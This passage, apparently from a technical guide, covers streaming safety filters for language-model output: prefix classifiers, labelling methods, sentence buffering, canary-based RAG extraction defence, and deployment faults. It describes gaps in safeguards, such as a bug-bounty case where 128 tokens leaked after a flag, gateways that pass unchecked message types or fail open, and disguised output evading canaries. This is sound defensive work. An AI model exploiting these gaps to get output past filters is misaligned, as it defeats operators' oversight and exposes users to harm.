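**Short retention** deletes everything after a set time, including personal data that no detector found. It also limits the size of a leak. At a million answers a day, a leak could expose seven million answers if the company keeps its logs for a week, or 90 million if it keeps them for 90 days. According to AWS's logging guide, Bedrock's logs remain until the customer deletes the logging configuration, but AWS also says that customers control how long they retain them. A company that wants a limit therefore has to set one for its logs, analytics and exports, or copies of the text will remain after the logs are deleted.

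Short retention limits hinder slow investigations most. If a user complains about an answer on day ten, an operator that deletes answers after a week has no copy to check. The operator could keep flagged answers until a reviewer has dealt with them, but most of those may be harmless. If the filter catches 1,000 real violations in a day and raises 10,000 false alarms, ten out of every eleven answers kept longer are harmless.

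## Classifiers that judge unfinished text

The sooner a filter stops a harmful answer, the less of it is left on the reader's screen and in the logs. How soon it can stop the answer depends partly on its training. Most safety classifiers are trained on finished answers, each labeled harmful or harmless, and they are bad at judging a prefix, the part of a streamed answer that exists so far. Streaming classifiers are trained on prefixes instead.

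### Why training on whole answers isn't enough

Li and colleagues trained four classifiers on complete responses from FineHarm, their dataset of 29,000 prompts and responses. They tested each classifier on complete responses and, separately, on every prefix of each response, as if the text were being streamed. In the prefix test, a response counted as harmful once enough prefixes had scored above the threshold.

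Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful responses that the filter flags. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high. The table uses macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and harmless responses. A perfect score is 100. The last column shows the scores of a classifier that Li and colleagues trained on token labels.

| Base model | Trained and tested on whole responses | Trained on whole responses, tested on prefixes | Trained on token labels, tested on prefixes |
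|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 96.44 | 93.21 | – |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.74 | 88.77 | 95.64 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.19 | 87.79 | 97.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.75 | 78.60 | 97.45 |

The largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, lost 14 points when it judged prefixes because it raised more false alarms. It flagged 6.7 percent of harmless responses when it read them whole and 36.8 percent when it judged them piece by piece, although its recall on harmful responses rose from 92.3 to 98.4 percent.

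One reason for the drop is that the classifiers were trained only on complete examples, so a fragment such as "To prepare this, you will need" is unlike anything in their training data. Checking every prefix also creates more chances for a false alarm, since a 600-token answer has 600 prefixes and only a few need to score too high. Li and colleagues chose how many high scores were needed to flag a response, from 1 to 10, using the best number for each classifier, so a poor choice of that number doesn't explain the drop.

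The 7B figures probably exaggerate the problem. On whole responses, that model scored more than five points below the 1.5B model from the same family, which is odd for a larger model and suggests that its training went badly. The 1.5B figures are more reliable. That model scored 10.4 points lower on prefixes than on whole responses, and training on token labels recovered all but 0.3 points of the difference.

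*Run One, Get Two* (Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar, 2026) supports the main finding with a separate experiment on ToRA, an add-on that scores a language model's output during generation. When ToRA was trained only on labels at the end of each text, it classified finished responses well, with an F1 of about 81.5, but caught only 19.9 percent of harmful responses while they were still being generated. Adding labels at 128 positions inside each response raised that detection rate to 83.5 percent and barely changed the F1 on finished text.

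The weakness caused misses here and false alarms in the FineHarm test because the thresholds differed. Zibakhsh and colleagues set theirs so that the add-on would flag at most 5 percent of harmless responses. A filter that scores fragments unreliably can meet that limit only with a very high threshold, and most harmful responses then score below it.

### Waiting for several harmful tokens

The token-trained classifier in the table is the streaming content monitor. To create its training labels, Li and colleagues had a language model mark each sentence as harmful or harmless. Within harmful sentences, they labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and the function words, such as "of" and "the", as harmless.

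During training, the monitor scores each token and also the response as a whole. A penalty discourages it from calling a response harmful while finding no harmful token in it:

penalty = −log(1 − h + h × m)

Here h is the estimated probability that the whole response is harmful, and m is the highest probability given to any token. If h is 0.9 and m is 0.1, the penalty is 1.66. If both are 0.9, the penalty is 0.09. The penalty passes information about the whole response to the token scores. Without it, the 1.5B monitor's macro F1 fell from 97.91 to 92.53. After training, Li and colleagues remove the whole-response scorer, which has no use while the response is unfinished.

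In use, the monitor counts the tokens whose scores reach a threshold and stops the response at the kth one:

stop at the first token i for which (harmful tokens among 1 to i) ≥ k

With k = 1, one mistaken score is enough to stop an answer. As k increased in their tests, the share of stopped answers that were harmless fell from about 16 to 2 percent, but the share of harmful answers that the monitor missed rose from about 1 to 9 percent. It misses some because they contain fewer than k tokens that it recognises as harmful.

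The rule works less well on long answers, because the k flagged tokens can be far apart and the count never goes down. Suppose the monitor wrongly flags one harmless token in 500, at random, and k is 3. It would stop about 12 percent of harmless 600-token answers and 94 percent of 3,000-token ones. Real errors cluster, so the true figures would differ, but the risk still grows with length. CuSum avoids this because its running total falls towards zero in harmless text.

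HaloGuard 2.0 avoids it by stopping the answer only when a single token scores at least 0.975 or two consecutive tokens both score at least 0.70. Lenin and colleagues included the single-token condition so that the filter could also stop very short harmful answers.

Li and colleagues report that the monitor stopped harmful responses after 18 percent of their tokens on average. It stopped about half of them within the first 10 percent, and more than 80 percent within the first 30 percent. These percentages are measured from the start of the response rather than from where the harm begins. Harmful responses in FineHarm average about 416 words and 21 sentences, so 18 percent is about 75 words, or nearly four sentences. Nearly half of the sentences in these responses are harmful, and harmful words are spread fairly evenly through them, so a reader would typically see one or two harmful sentences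 before the monitor stopped the response.

In the running example, the point 18 percent of the way through the answer is token 108, twelve tokens before the harm begins. A monitor that stopped the answer there would be reacting to something other than the synthesis instructions.

### Four ways to label a prefix

To train a streaming classifier, researchers have to decide how to label the harmless opening of an answer that later becomes harmful. They have tried at least four methods.

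**The whole answer's label.** At Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, gave every prefix the label of the finished answer:

label at token t = y, for every t

Here y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one. The training loss is the sum of the prediction errors at every token, plus a smaller term for predicting the next word.

Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks openings such as "The" or "This" as unsafe whenever they occur in a harmful answer. But the same openings also occur in harmless answers, and the classifier learns from both. If "The" opens 1,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless training answers, the score that minimises the error is 0.25. With plenty of data, the classifier therefore learns how often an answer that starts this way is harmful. The objection is stronger for longer openings that occur only once or twice in the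 data.

Sharma and colleagues also tried training on the running maximum, the highest score so far:

score at token t = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

Training on the running maximum score matches how the filter works, since one high score stops the stream and later low scores can't restart it. If a harmless 600-token answer scores 0.9 at token 20, the running maximum stays at 0.9 or above for the remaining 580 tokens, and the training penalises it at every one. The classifier therefore learns to give high scores only when it has strong evidence. Sharma and colleagues found that this improved performance. However, each correction reaches only the highest-scoring token so far, whereas training on each token's own score lets the classifier learn from every position.

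The team behind SingProbe, a filter from the Chinese company Ant Group, also uses the whole answer's label but gives some tokens more weight than others. According to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the weight of each token is proportional to

exp(β × pₜ ÷ T)

where pₜ is the token's current risk score and T is a constant. Early in training, when all tokens score about the same, β is near zero and every token counts equally. As the scores spread out, β rises towards 1 and the riskier tokens count for more. The harmless opening of a harmful answer then has little influence, while a suspicious-looking token in a harmless answer gets a strong correction.

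**The first unsafe token.** Qwen3Guard-Stream, from Alibaba's Qwen team, learns from labels that change at the onset, token A:

label at token t = 0 if t < A, and 1 if t ≥ A

Finding the onset, A, takes a lot of computation. As Lenin and colleagues describe it, the Qwen team generates several continuations from every prefix and has a whole-response classifier judge them. The candidate onset is the earliest prefix from which most continuations are unsafe, and a language model then confirms it. The result depends on which models write and judge the continuations. It also depends on how a particular model splits text into tokens, which makes the labels harder to reuse.

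**The expected harm.** Kavumba and colleagues also generate continuations, but use the average harm directly as the label for their filter, StreamGuard:

label at token t = (harm of continuation 1 + … + harm of continuation M) ÷ M

The label for each prefix is the average harm score of 16 completed answers, made by having four models each write four continuations. A Qwen3Guard classifier scores each completed answer from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), so if four of the 16 are entirely harmful and the rest harmless, the label is 0.25. The opening "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, but it gets a high label if most continuations supply them. At the final token, the label is that of the actual answer.

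This is close to what Anthropic's method learns from a large dataset. Giving unfinished text the label of its finished answer is like sampling a single continuation, so the label is 0 or 1 even when the true risk is 0.25. An average of 16 continuations is typically within about 0.11 of that risk, so each example is more informative.

The extra information takes a lot of computing. Labelling every token of a 600-token answer requires 9,600 continuations. Labelling the first 64 tokens and every fourth one after that takes about 3,200. In tests, labelling about every eighth token throughout worked roughly as well, and would take about 1,200.

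**An onset built into the data.** For the second phase of HaloGuard 2.0's training, Lenin and colleagues generated the harmless opening and the harmful continuation as separate pieces, so they know exactly where the harm starts. The labels change from 0 to 1 at the onset, as in Qwen3Guard-Stream, but errors near the onset count for more:

weight of token t = λ if t is within 16 tokens of the onset, and 1 otherwise

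They set λ to 5 in the first phase and 3 in the second. This teaches the filter both whether and when to fire. One risk is that joining two separately generated pieces could leave a detectable change of style, which an answer that naturally drifts into harm wouldn't have.

The methods label the running example as follows. The expected-harm values are illustrative.

| Method | Label at token 60, in the sound explanation | Label at token 200, in the instructions | How researchers find the onset |
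|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer's label | 1 | 1 | They don't need it |
| First unsafe token | 0 | 1 | Continuations and a judge model |
| Expected harm | Perhaps 0.1 | Close to 1 | They don't need it |
| Built-in onset | 0 | 1 | They know it from generating the text |

*NExT-Guard* describes a filter that needs no token labels. It starts with a classifier trained on whole responses and applies a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The method selects about 32 features whose activity differs most between safe and unsafe examples, then adds up their weighted activity at each token. If this works, a whole-response classifier already contains much of the information needed to judge a prefix, even though its final score on a prefix is unreliable.

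NExT-Guard's benchmark results are less convincing than they look, because its lead comes entirely from one dataset. Its average F1 on three sets of responses was 84.3, against 77.0 for the best streaming rival. On SafeRLHF it scored 88.8 against that rival's 63.7, but on the other two sets it was 3.4 points behind and 0.2 points ahead.

### How early the filters fire

Kavumba and colleagues tested when filters fired on the 813 harmful responses described earlier. They counted a filter as on time if it fired by the end of the sentence marked as harmful, and late if it fired after that.

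| Filter | On time | Late | Never fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard, 8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 4B | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% |

StreamGuard leads the larger Qwen filter by 22 responses and the smaller one by 13, mainly because it misses fewer responses. The filters are late about equally often.

Kavumba and colleagues also ran the filters on harmless answers to risky-sounding questions, because false alarms can't be measured on harmful responses alone. StreamGuard and the larger Qwen filter each flagged about 17 of the 368 harmless answers, so StreamGuard's lead didn't come from flagging responses indiscriminately.

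How Kavumba and colleagues combined the continuations made more difference than the gap between the two filters. When they labelled each prefix by its most harmful continuation instead of the average, StreamGuard was on time in 95.1 percent of cases, but false alarms rose from 4.5 to 6.8 percent. With the least harmful continuation, it was on time in only 82.5 percent. The choice of model to write the continuations also mattered, because a model that tends to refuse or change course makes a dangerous prefix look safer than it is. StreamGuard was on time in 93.8 percent of cases when Llama 3 8B wrote all the continuations, and in 85.9 percent when Qwen2.5 7B did.

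Zibakhsh and colleagues used the same 813 responses but measured the delay in tokens. They also set each filter's threshold so that it flagged at most 5 percent, or at most 1 percent, of a set of harmless responses. They tested the smallest version of the Qwen filter, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

| Filter | Caught at the 5% limit | Median delay, in tokens | Caught at the 1% limit | Median delay, in tokens |
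|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 | 61.0% | 17 |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 | 48.5% | 12 |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 | 59.5% | 8.3 |

ToRA was the fastest, but part of its lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream comes from stopping after one unsafe token, while Qwen3Guard-Stream needs two in a row. Zibakhsh and colleagues also used Qwen3Guard-Stream to label where harm starts in ToRA's training data. In a single pilot run without those labels, ToRA caught 85.0 percent of harmful responses at the 5 percent limit, but with a median delay of 25 tokens. The labels seem mainly to make the filter faster.

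For an operator, the misses matter more than the delays. Even a 17-token delay is only about 13 words, which a model writing 80 tokens a second produces in a fifth of a second. But with false alarms limited to 1 percent, the best of the three filters missed 39 percent of the harmful responses. Reducing false alarms mostly led to more misses, because many harmful responses never reached the higher threshold, whereas in the theory of change detection it adds a little delay.

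A threshold that meets a false-alarm limit on one set of answers may also exceed that limit on another. With thresholds set for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the filters flagged between 4.8 and 8.6 percent of a different collection of harmless responses. An operator should therefore set the threshold using answers from its own product.

### Keeping up with the model

A filter that scores every token also has to run as fast as the model writes. Zibakhsh and colleagues ran a small model on a single graphics card and measured 336 tokens a second without a filter. Adding a separate Qwen3Guard-Stream model of the same size cut the speed to 181, while ToRA cut it to 325 and SingProbe to 331.

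ToRA and SingProbe need little extra computation because they reuse calculations that the model has already made. This requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who calls a commercial model over the internet can't add them. Filters that read only the text, such as StreamGuard and HaloGuard, work with any model. The measurements cover one user at a time on a local machine, where the graphics card has more spare computing power than it would on a server handling many users.

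Published per-token times can make a filter seem faster than it is on any single response. Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard takes 0.37 milliseconds per token when it monitors 64 responses at once. That figure is an average over a 23.7-millisecond step in which the filter scores one new token from each response. HaloGuard therefore scores about 42 tokens a second in each response, while the commercial models mentioned earlier write 53 to 78.

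If the server sent 80 tokens a second, the filter would fall further behind as the answer went on. If it had to score token 135 to recognise the violation in the running example, it would do so after 3.2 seconds, when the server had already sent about 256 tokens. The exposure would be about 137 tokens instead of 16. The lag is probably fixable, since the filter could score several waiting tokens in one step, and Lenin and colleagues mention a standard optimisation they hadn't applied. But an operator should compare the model's speed with the filter's speed per response, not with its total output.

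### Filters that judge the question instead of the answer

In both the timing test and HaloGuard's first training set, the harm nearly always starts at the beginning of the answer. A filter can do well on such data by relying on the user's question and barely using the answer.

Lenin and colleagues call this the prompt shortcut and tested for it with 332 matched pairs. Each pair consists of one prompt and two answers, one that turns harmful partway through and one that stays safe. The filter has to read the answers to tell them apart. The model from HaloGuard's first training phase did poorly:

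| What the filter did | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fired only on the harmful answer (correct) | 46 | 13.9% |
| Fired on both answers | 152 | 45.8% |
| Fired on neither answer | 134 | 40.4% |
| Fired only on the safe answer | 0 | 0% |

On the harmful answers, the filter typically first fired 40 tokens before the harm began. In 86 percent of pairs, it gave both answers the same verdict, and the prompt is the most obvious thing they have in common. In the other 46 pairs, it flagged only the harmful answer, so the text of the answers must have had some influence. Lenin and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they argue that the filter must be judging the prompt because it never flagged only the safe answer, as a filter that read the answers sometimes would.

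The shortcut also causes false alarms in ordinary use. In a later version of HaloGuard, 37.4 percent of false alarms came within the first three tokens of the answer. A filter like this could interrupt a model's refusal because the request was harmful, or cut off the answer to the nurse who asks about overdose thresholds before it gives any facts.

Lenin and colleagues corrected the filter with 106,043 new answers in matched pairs. Two earlier attempts had gone wrong. In the first, they relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching harmful ones. This halved the false-alarm rate but lowered recall by 17 points, because the filter began to treat whole topics as safe. In the second, different models wrote the safe and harmful answers. The filter's accuracy on matched pairs rose from 13.9 to 88 percent, but its average F1 on six standard benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points.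 Lenin and colleagues think the filter had partly learned to recognise the models' writing styles. In the final data, the same model wrote both answers in each pair.

Lenin and colleagues then averaged the corrected model's weights with the original's. On the six benchmarks, the released filter's F1 rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and its false alarms fell from 1,465 to 912. These results probably overstate the improvement somewhat, because they based some of the new training data on the original model's mistakes on the same benchmarks. They also tuned the thresholds on these benchmarks, although tuning on one half and testing on the other still gave an F1 of 83.3.

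Averaging improved the benchmark scores but made the filter worse at catching answers that, like the pesticide answer, turn harmful partway through. In an earlier round, the corrected model alone caught 72.6 percent of these answers and had a benchmark F1 of 76.3. The equal average caught only 47.6 percent but had an F1 of 81.0. Lenin and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and suggest that operators who care most about early detection give the corrected model more weight.

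Other filters also seem to fire too early. *NExT-Guard* shows two competing filters firing before the first harmful token, and one of them is SCM-7B, the 7B version of the streaming content monitor. Some of the early stops behind its 18 percent average may therefore be premature. The evidence is limited because the comparison covers only responses in which the harm was easy to locate, and it presents the result as a chart of positions without figures.

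A classifier can be right to fire before any harmful text appears. StreamGuard is meant to fire early when a harmful continuation is likely, and a good forecast keeps the user from seeing any of the harmful text. To tell a good forecast from a premature alarm, researchers need harmless answers that begin the same way.

### A benchmark with harmless openings

SingStreamBench, the test set mentioned earlier from the *SingProbe Technical Report*, includes such answers. Its creators started with prompts and responses from existing datasets, kept those whose labels three language models agreed on, and built six tiers from them:

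| Tier | Prompt | Answer | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Original | Original | Ordinary performance |
| 1 | Harmful | Safe refusal | Whether the filter reacts to the prompt alone |
| 2 | Original | Safe opening and safe continuation | Whether the filter reacts to the opening alone |
| 3 | Original | Background or disclaimer, then the harmful answer | Whether a harmless opening delays the filter |
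| 4 | Background text, then the original | Harmful answer | Whether extra context in the prompt confuses the filter |
| 5 | One harmful question among harmless ones | Harmless text, then the harmful answer | Whether the filter copes with both difficulties |

A filter that uses the prompt shortcut should fail tier 1, and one that always fires early should fail tier 2.

The onset is the start of the sentence that first makes the text unsafe. A language model, Kimi-K2.6, found it by judging each answer one sentence at a time, with the earlier sentences included. The SingProbe team preferred this to FineHarm's word-level labels, which it found noisy. A word such as "mix" isn't harmful by itself, and whether a sentence is harmful depends on the text around it. People checked the 210 examples in the main benchmark, and a larger version has 2,428.

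The team measured performance with token-level AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen token from the harmful part scores higher than one from a harmless part. A perfect filter has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

| Filter | FineHarm | SingStreamBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 8B | 0.9549 | 0.8684 |
| SingProbe | 0.9549 | 0.9599 |
| SingProbe's design, with every token weighted equally | 0.9467 | 0.9175 |
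| SingProbe's design, with the training method of a rival called Kelp | 0.9509 | 0.9090 |

SingProbe and the Qwen filter tie on FineHarm but are nine points apart on SingStreamBench, where many answers open harmlessly. Weighting risky tokens accounts for about four points, since the equal-weight version used the same base model and data. A reproduction of the method in Anthropic's later Constitutional Classifiers++ scored 0.9533, close to SingProbe.

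The Kelp version shows why a score for the whole answer can't replace a test of timing. It was slightly better than SingProbe at separating harmful answers from harmless ones on SingStreamBench (0.9936 against 0.9922), but much worse at locating the harm.

SingStreamBench may favour SingProbe, its creators' own filter. Zibakhsh and colleagues point out that the language model that marked the benchmark's onsets also labelled SingProbe's training data, which the team hasn't released. In their own comparison of SingProbe, Qwen3Guard-Stream and ToRA, the ranking depended on whose test they used. On the Qwen team's 813 responses, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught the most at the 5 percent limit and SingProbe the fewest. On SingStreamBench, SingProbe separated harmful answers from harmless ones best, with an AUC of 98.6 percent, against 94.5 for Qwen3Guard-Stream and 92.8 for ToRA. The filters may partly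 have learned their own team's idea of what counts as harmful and where the harm starts.

AUC also shows whether harmful tokens tend to score higher, but an operator has to choose a threshold for stopping the response, and AUC doesn't give the number of false alarms or the delay at that threshold. Another problem arises when the onset is marked at the start of a sentence. If the sentence begins "To prepare this, you will need", those words are labeled harmful, and a filter loses marks for giving them low scores. Kavumba and colleagues measure from the end of the sentence for this reason.

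An operator choosing a filter could avoid most of these problems by building a small set of matched pairs from its own users' questions. People would mark where the harm starts, and the operator would run each filter at the threshold it plans to use. It could then measure how many harmless answers each filter interrupts and how much of each harmful answer is shown before the filter interrupts it.

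## Checking text before it is released

Even a good streaming classifier usually needs a few words to recognise a violation. To keep those words from the user, the operator has to hold text on the server until the filter has passed it. The main decision is how much text to hold at a time.

### Holding the whole answer

With full buffering, the server collects the entire answer, the filter judges it once, and the user receives either all of it or none. In the running example, a 250-millisecond check brings the wait to 7.75 seconds from the model's first token.

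An average adult needs almost two minutes to read such an answer, so the delay adds only about 7 percent to the reading time. But the wait grows with the length of the answer, and a 3,000-token answer would take nearly 38 seconds to appear.

In exchange, the filter gets a finished text, which is what most safety classifiers were trained on, and it makes one decision instead of dozens. A false alarm doesn't cut an answer off mid-sentence, and the server can generate a second answer before the user has seen any of the first. There is also time for a slower, more accurate judge. One that takes two seconds would lengthen the wait by about a quarter if it ran once, but would be far too slow to run on every sentence.

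### Releasing one sentence at a time

*SentGuard* describes a way to avoid most of that wait. The server holds only one or two sentences at a time, and the filter works while the model is writing. With 25-token sentences and the same 250-millisecond check, it would work like this:

1. The model writes the first sentence in 0.31 seconds. The server holds it, so the screen stays empty.
2. The model starts the second sentence while the filter judges the first. The verdict comes at 0.56 seconds, and the page shows the first sentence.
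3. The model finishes the second sentence at 0.63 seconds. The filter judges it together with the first, and the page shows it at 0.88 seconds.
4. The process repeats until the answer ends. If the filter flags a sentence, the server stops the model and discards that sentence and anything written after it.

The user starts reading after 0.56 seconds instead of 7.75, and the last sentence appears at 7.75 seconds either way. Pausing the model during each check would protect the user equally well, but the 24 pauses would add six seconds.

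If each sentence is checked while the model writes the next, only the last check adds to the total time, as long as a check takes less time than the model needs to write a sentence. Checks that took 0.5 seconds would fall another 0.19 seconds behind the model with each sentence, and the end of the answer would arrive almost five seconds after the model had finished. Few readers would notice, because an average adult needs nearly five seconds to read each 25-token sentence.

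The delays in *SentGuard* are shorter than these because its chunks and checks are shorter. The test responses averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and a check took 36 milliseconds on average. At writing speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second, the checks added 36 milliseconds to the whole response if the model kept writing during them, compared with 576 if it paused for each one. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote chunks slightly faster than the filter could check them, and the delay rose to about 100 milliseconds.

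These delays are estimates from replayed responses and an average check time, so they leave out network delay and any queue at a busy filter. They are also delays at the end of the response, and users are more likely to notice a delay at the start. By the same figures, a model writing 80 tokens a second would show its first chunk after 0.16 seconds.

Ten tokens is short for a sentence, but SentGuard's splitter ends a "sentence" at every comma as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. It also splits numbers such as 3.5 at the decimal point. A bulleted list may contain none of these marks, so a product that uses the same rule should also set a maximum length for each segment. Otherwise, the user could wait for the entire list.

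### What SentGuard catches

Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard flagged 90.5 percent of unsafe responses within two sentences. It also flagged 7.41 percent of harmless responses at some point. The results vary considerably between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Unsafe responses flagged at the first sentence | Within two sentences | Within six sentences | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
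| BeaverTails | 76.3% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 7.9% |
| Safe-RLHF | 96.4% | 98.3% | 99.7% | 15.2% |
| XSTest | 89.7% | 92.3% | 100% | 4.6% |
| WildGuardTest | 83.5% | 88.7% | 94.4% | 4.5% |
| StreamSafe | 54.6% | 89.8% | 99.8% | About 4.8% (from the average) |

The server withholds the sentence that the filter flags, so a user sees nothing of a response flagged at its first sentence. On average, this happens with 80 percent of the unsafe responses. In another 10 percent, the user sees one "sentence" of about ten tokens.

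Like the streaming content monitor's 18 percent, though, these counts start at the beginning of the response, regardless of where the harm begins. The 90.5 percent therefore mostly reflects responses that are harmful from the start.

At a false-alarm rate of 7.41 percent, a filter would interrupt about one harmless answer in 13. Everyday traffic should cause fewer false alarms than safety benchmarks, which contain many borderline cases. Sharma and colleagues report that one version of Anthropic's classifiers increased refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, although those classifiers covered a much narrower range of content.

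SentGuard can also label a sentence "uncertain", which the streaming tests count as a flag. An operator could instead let uncertain sentences through, which would reduce false alarms but delay some stops. The buffer also lets the operator hold an uncertain sentence until the next one makes its meaning clear.

On WildGuardTest, SentGuard did much better than Qwen3Guard-Stream, which flagged 52.8 percent of unsafe responses within two sentences at a similar false-alarm rate (4.0 percent against 4.5). SentGuard's result on StreamSafe is less independent, because the same team built that benchmark and labelled it in the same way as SentGuard's training data. An operator who puts an ordinary whole-response filter behind a sentence buffer can get many false alarms. On StreamSafe, three of the four filters used this way flagged between 45 and 59 percent of the harmless responses.

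Stopping early also saves computation, because the model doesn't generate the rest of the response. The average saving per unsafe response ranged from 64 tokens on BeaverTails to 451 on WildGuardTest.

### What a passed chunk can still contain

*SentGuard* acknowledges that its buffer "does not eliminate all possible exposure". One reason is that the filter can pass a chunk containing the first words of a violation before it has enough evidence to recognise them.

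Suppose that the harm in the running example starts at token 140 instead of 120, and that the server holds 50 tokens at a time. As before, the filter needs 15 tokens beyond the onset, so it can't recognise the violation until token 155. It finds nothing wrong with the chunk that ends at token 150, and the server releases 11 harmful tokens, or about eight words. The filter flags the next chunk, and the server withholds it. If the server had released tokens without waiting for these checks, 81 harmful tokens would have gone out.

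The chunk size affects how often this happens. The table assumes that violations start at random points and that the filter always needs the same 15 tokens:

| Tokens held at a time | First text appears after | Violations that partly get out | Average harmful tokens released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.56 s | 60% | 4.8 |
| 50 | 0.88 s | 30% | 2.4 |
| 200 | 2.75 s | 7.5% | 0.6 |
| 600 (the whole answer) | 7.75 s | 2.5% | 0.2 |

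At most 15 harmful tokens get out in any of these cases. Even full buffering lets some through, because a violation that starts very close to the end of the response never provides enough evidence to be detected.

Checking whole sentences should work better than this table suggests, because many violations start at the beginning of a sentence. If a 25-token sentence is harmful from its first word, the filter has 24 more tokens to judge, which is more than the 15 it needs. A ten-token chunk is too short to provide that many.

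The operator can close most of this gap by releasing slightly less than the filter has passed. After the check at token 150, the server would release text only up to token 135 and hold the last 15 tokens until the next check. A violation that starts at token 140 would never leave the server. Readers would hardly notice the extra delay, because they would have 35 tokens to read after the first check.

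The margin is hard to choose because no real filter has a fixed detection delay. A margin of 17 tokens, Qwen3Guard-Stream's median delay at the 1 percent false-alarm limit, would cover only about half of the violations it caught.

### Text that crosses a boundary

A boundary can also split text that the filter would recognise if it were whole. If one chunk ends with "You can call her on 555-" and the next begins with "0142", neither contains a complete phone number.

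The usual remedy is to overlap the windows, as NeMo Guardrails does with its 50 tokens of context. SentGuard rechecks the entire response each time. Guardrails AI, a toolkit for validating model output, can check each sentence separately. This saves money when a check is expensive, but the filter then can't compare the sentence with earlier text.

Overlap improves detection, but it can't take back text that the server has already released. If the first chunk has gone out, the user already has half of the phone number by the time the filter detects it. To withhold the whole number, the server has to hold the first chunk until the second arrives.

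Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, use this principle to protect chatbots that answer from a company's private documents. Attackers try to make such a chatbot copy out its documents passage by passage. The defence, CanaryRAG, adds meaningless strings called canaries to the passages before the model receives them. A canary serves no purpose in a normal answer, so if one appears in the output, the model is probably copying the passages.

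The server divides the output into buffers at least as long as the longest canary and follows one rule:

release buffer i − 1 only if buffers i − 1 and i, joined together, contain no canary

For example, the canary might be eight tokens long and each buffer ten. If the model writes the canary at tokens 17 to 24, it starts in the second buffer and ends in the third. The server is still holding the second buffer when the third fills, so the joined text contains the complete canary and the user has received only tokens 1 to 10. A string no longer than one buffer can't stretch across three, so the rule always catches it before any part is sent. At 80 tokens a second, holding the extra buffer delays the text by an eighth of a second.

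The published formula starts with the second buffer, so a developer who implements the rule needs a separate check for answers that fit into one buffer. The formula also compares tokens, but a model can split the same characters into different tokens depending on the surrounding text, so comparing characters is safer.

Xie and colleagues tested CanaryRAG on three chatbots against two kinds of attack. On average, attackers recovered 4 percent as much of the documents as they did without a defence. At most 0.15 percent of ordinary questions caused a false alarm.

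But the rule guarantees only that an exact string stays on the server. Looking for canaries caught 98.2 percent of ordinary attacks but only 23.4 percent of those that made the model disguise its output. Xie and colleagues raised that figure to 95.6 percent by running the model a second time in parallel, with an instruction to reveal the canaries. If the second run doesn't reveal them, the user's request is probably interfering with that instruction. A chatbot with this defence needs nearly twice as much computing as an unprotected one.

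No buffer shorter than the answer can give a similar guarantee for harmful meaning, because a set of instructions, unlike a canary, has no known maximum length. An answer might name an ingredient in the second paragraph and give the temperature in the ninth, with neither paragraph objectionable alone. The server would release the second paragraph before the model had written the ninth.

There is also no exact test for meaning, as there is for whether a canary appears in the text. Xie and colleagues point out that a legitimate answer and a leak draw on the same documents, so a filter that measures similarity of meaning can't reliably distinguish them. Holding the answer until it is complete lets the filter check all the parts together, but the filter can still misjudge them.

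### Faults between the verdict and the cut-off

Even a correct verdict protects nobody until the server acts on it. Sharma and colleagues ran a bug bounty for which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a model guarded by its classifiers. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for getting the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

One submission at first looked like a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on nearly every question. An investigation showed that the classifier had flagged the harmful output, but an implementation error had let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterwards.

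At 80 tokens a second, 128 tokens is about 96 words, or 1.6 seconds of text. The same fault in the running example's parallel filter could have let the stream continue from token 170 to token 298, increasing the exposure from 51 tokens to 179. The fault would not have appeared in a log that recorded only the verdicts. Sharma and colleagues conclude that testers should attack the deployment software as well as the classifier.

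This kind of fault can occur wherever text waits between the model and the user. A stop command, for instance, might halt the model but still let tokens already in the queue reach the user. A filter meant to check text before release can also miss some of it. AISIX's *Guardrail Behavior* describes a gateway that holds streamed answers, either whole or in windows, and releases what passes. On two of its routes, the gateway lets through correctly formatted messages of an unfamiliar type without checking them. The gateway also doesn't check the reasoning text that some models produce before their answer.

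By default, AISIX blocks an answer that is too large for the buffer, which holds 262,144 bytes, or more than 40,000 English words. The operator can choose to release such answers unchecked, but the gateway doesn't record these releases as bypasses, so an operator who looks only for recorded bypasses would miss them.

LangWatch, which also makes a gateway, documents a similar gap in its metrics. If the check on a streamed chunk fails, the text goes through, but the metric for failing open doesn't count the failure. It appears only in the request's trace, so a dashboard built on the metric could look normal throughout an outage.

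LangWatch's documentation is also inconsistent about what the client receives when the gateway blocks a chunk. One page describes an error message, but elsewhere LangWatch states that the stream ends with the usual end-of-answer marker and no error. In the second case, a program can't tell a blocked answer from a short one and might save the fragment as complete.

### When the user disconnects

A check that runs at the end of an answer may not run if the answer is interrupted. A user who closes the tab just before the end has already seen almost all of the answer, and the operator may have no result from the check.

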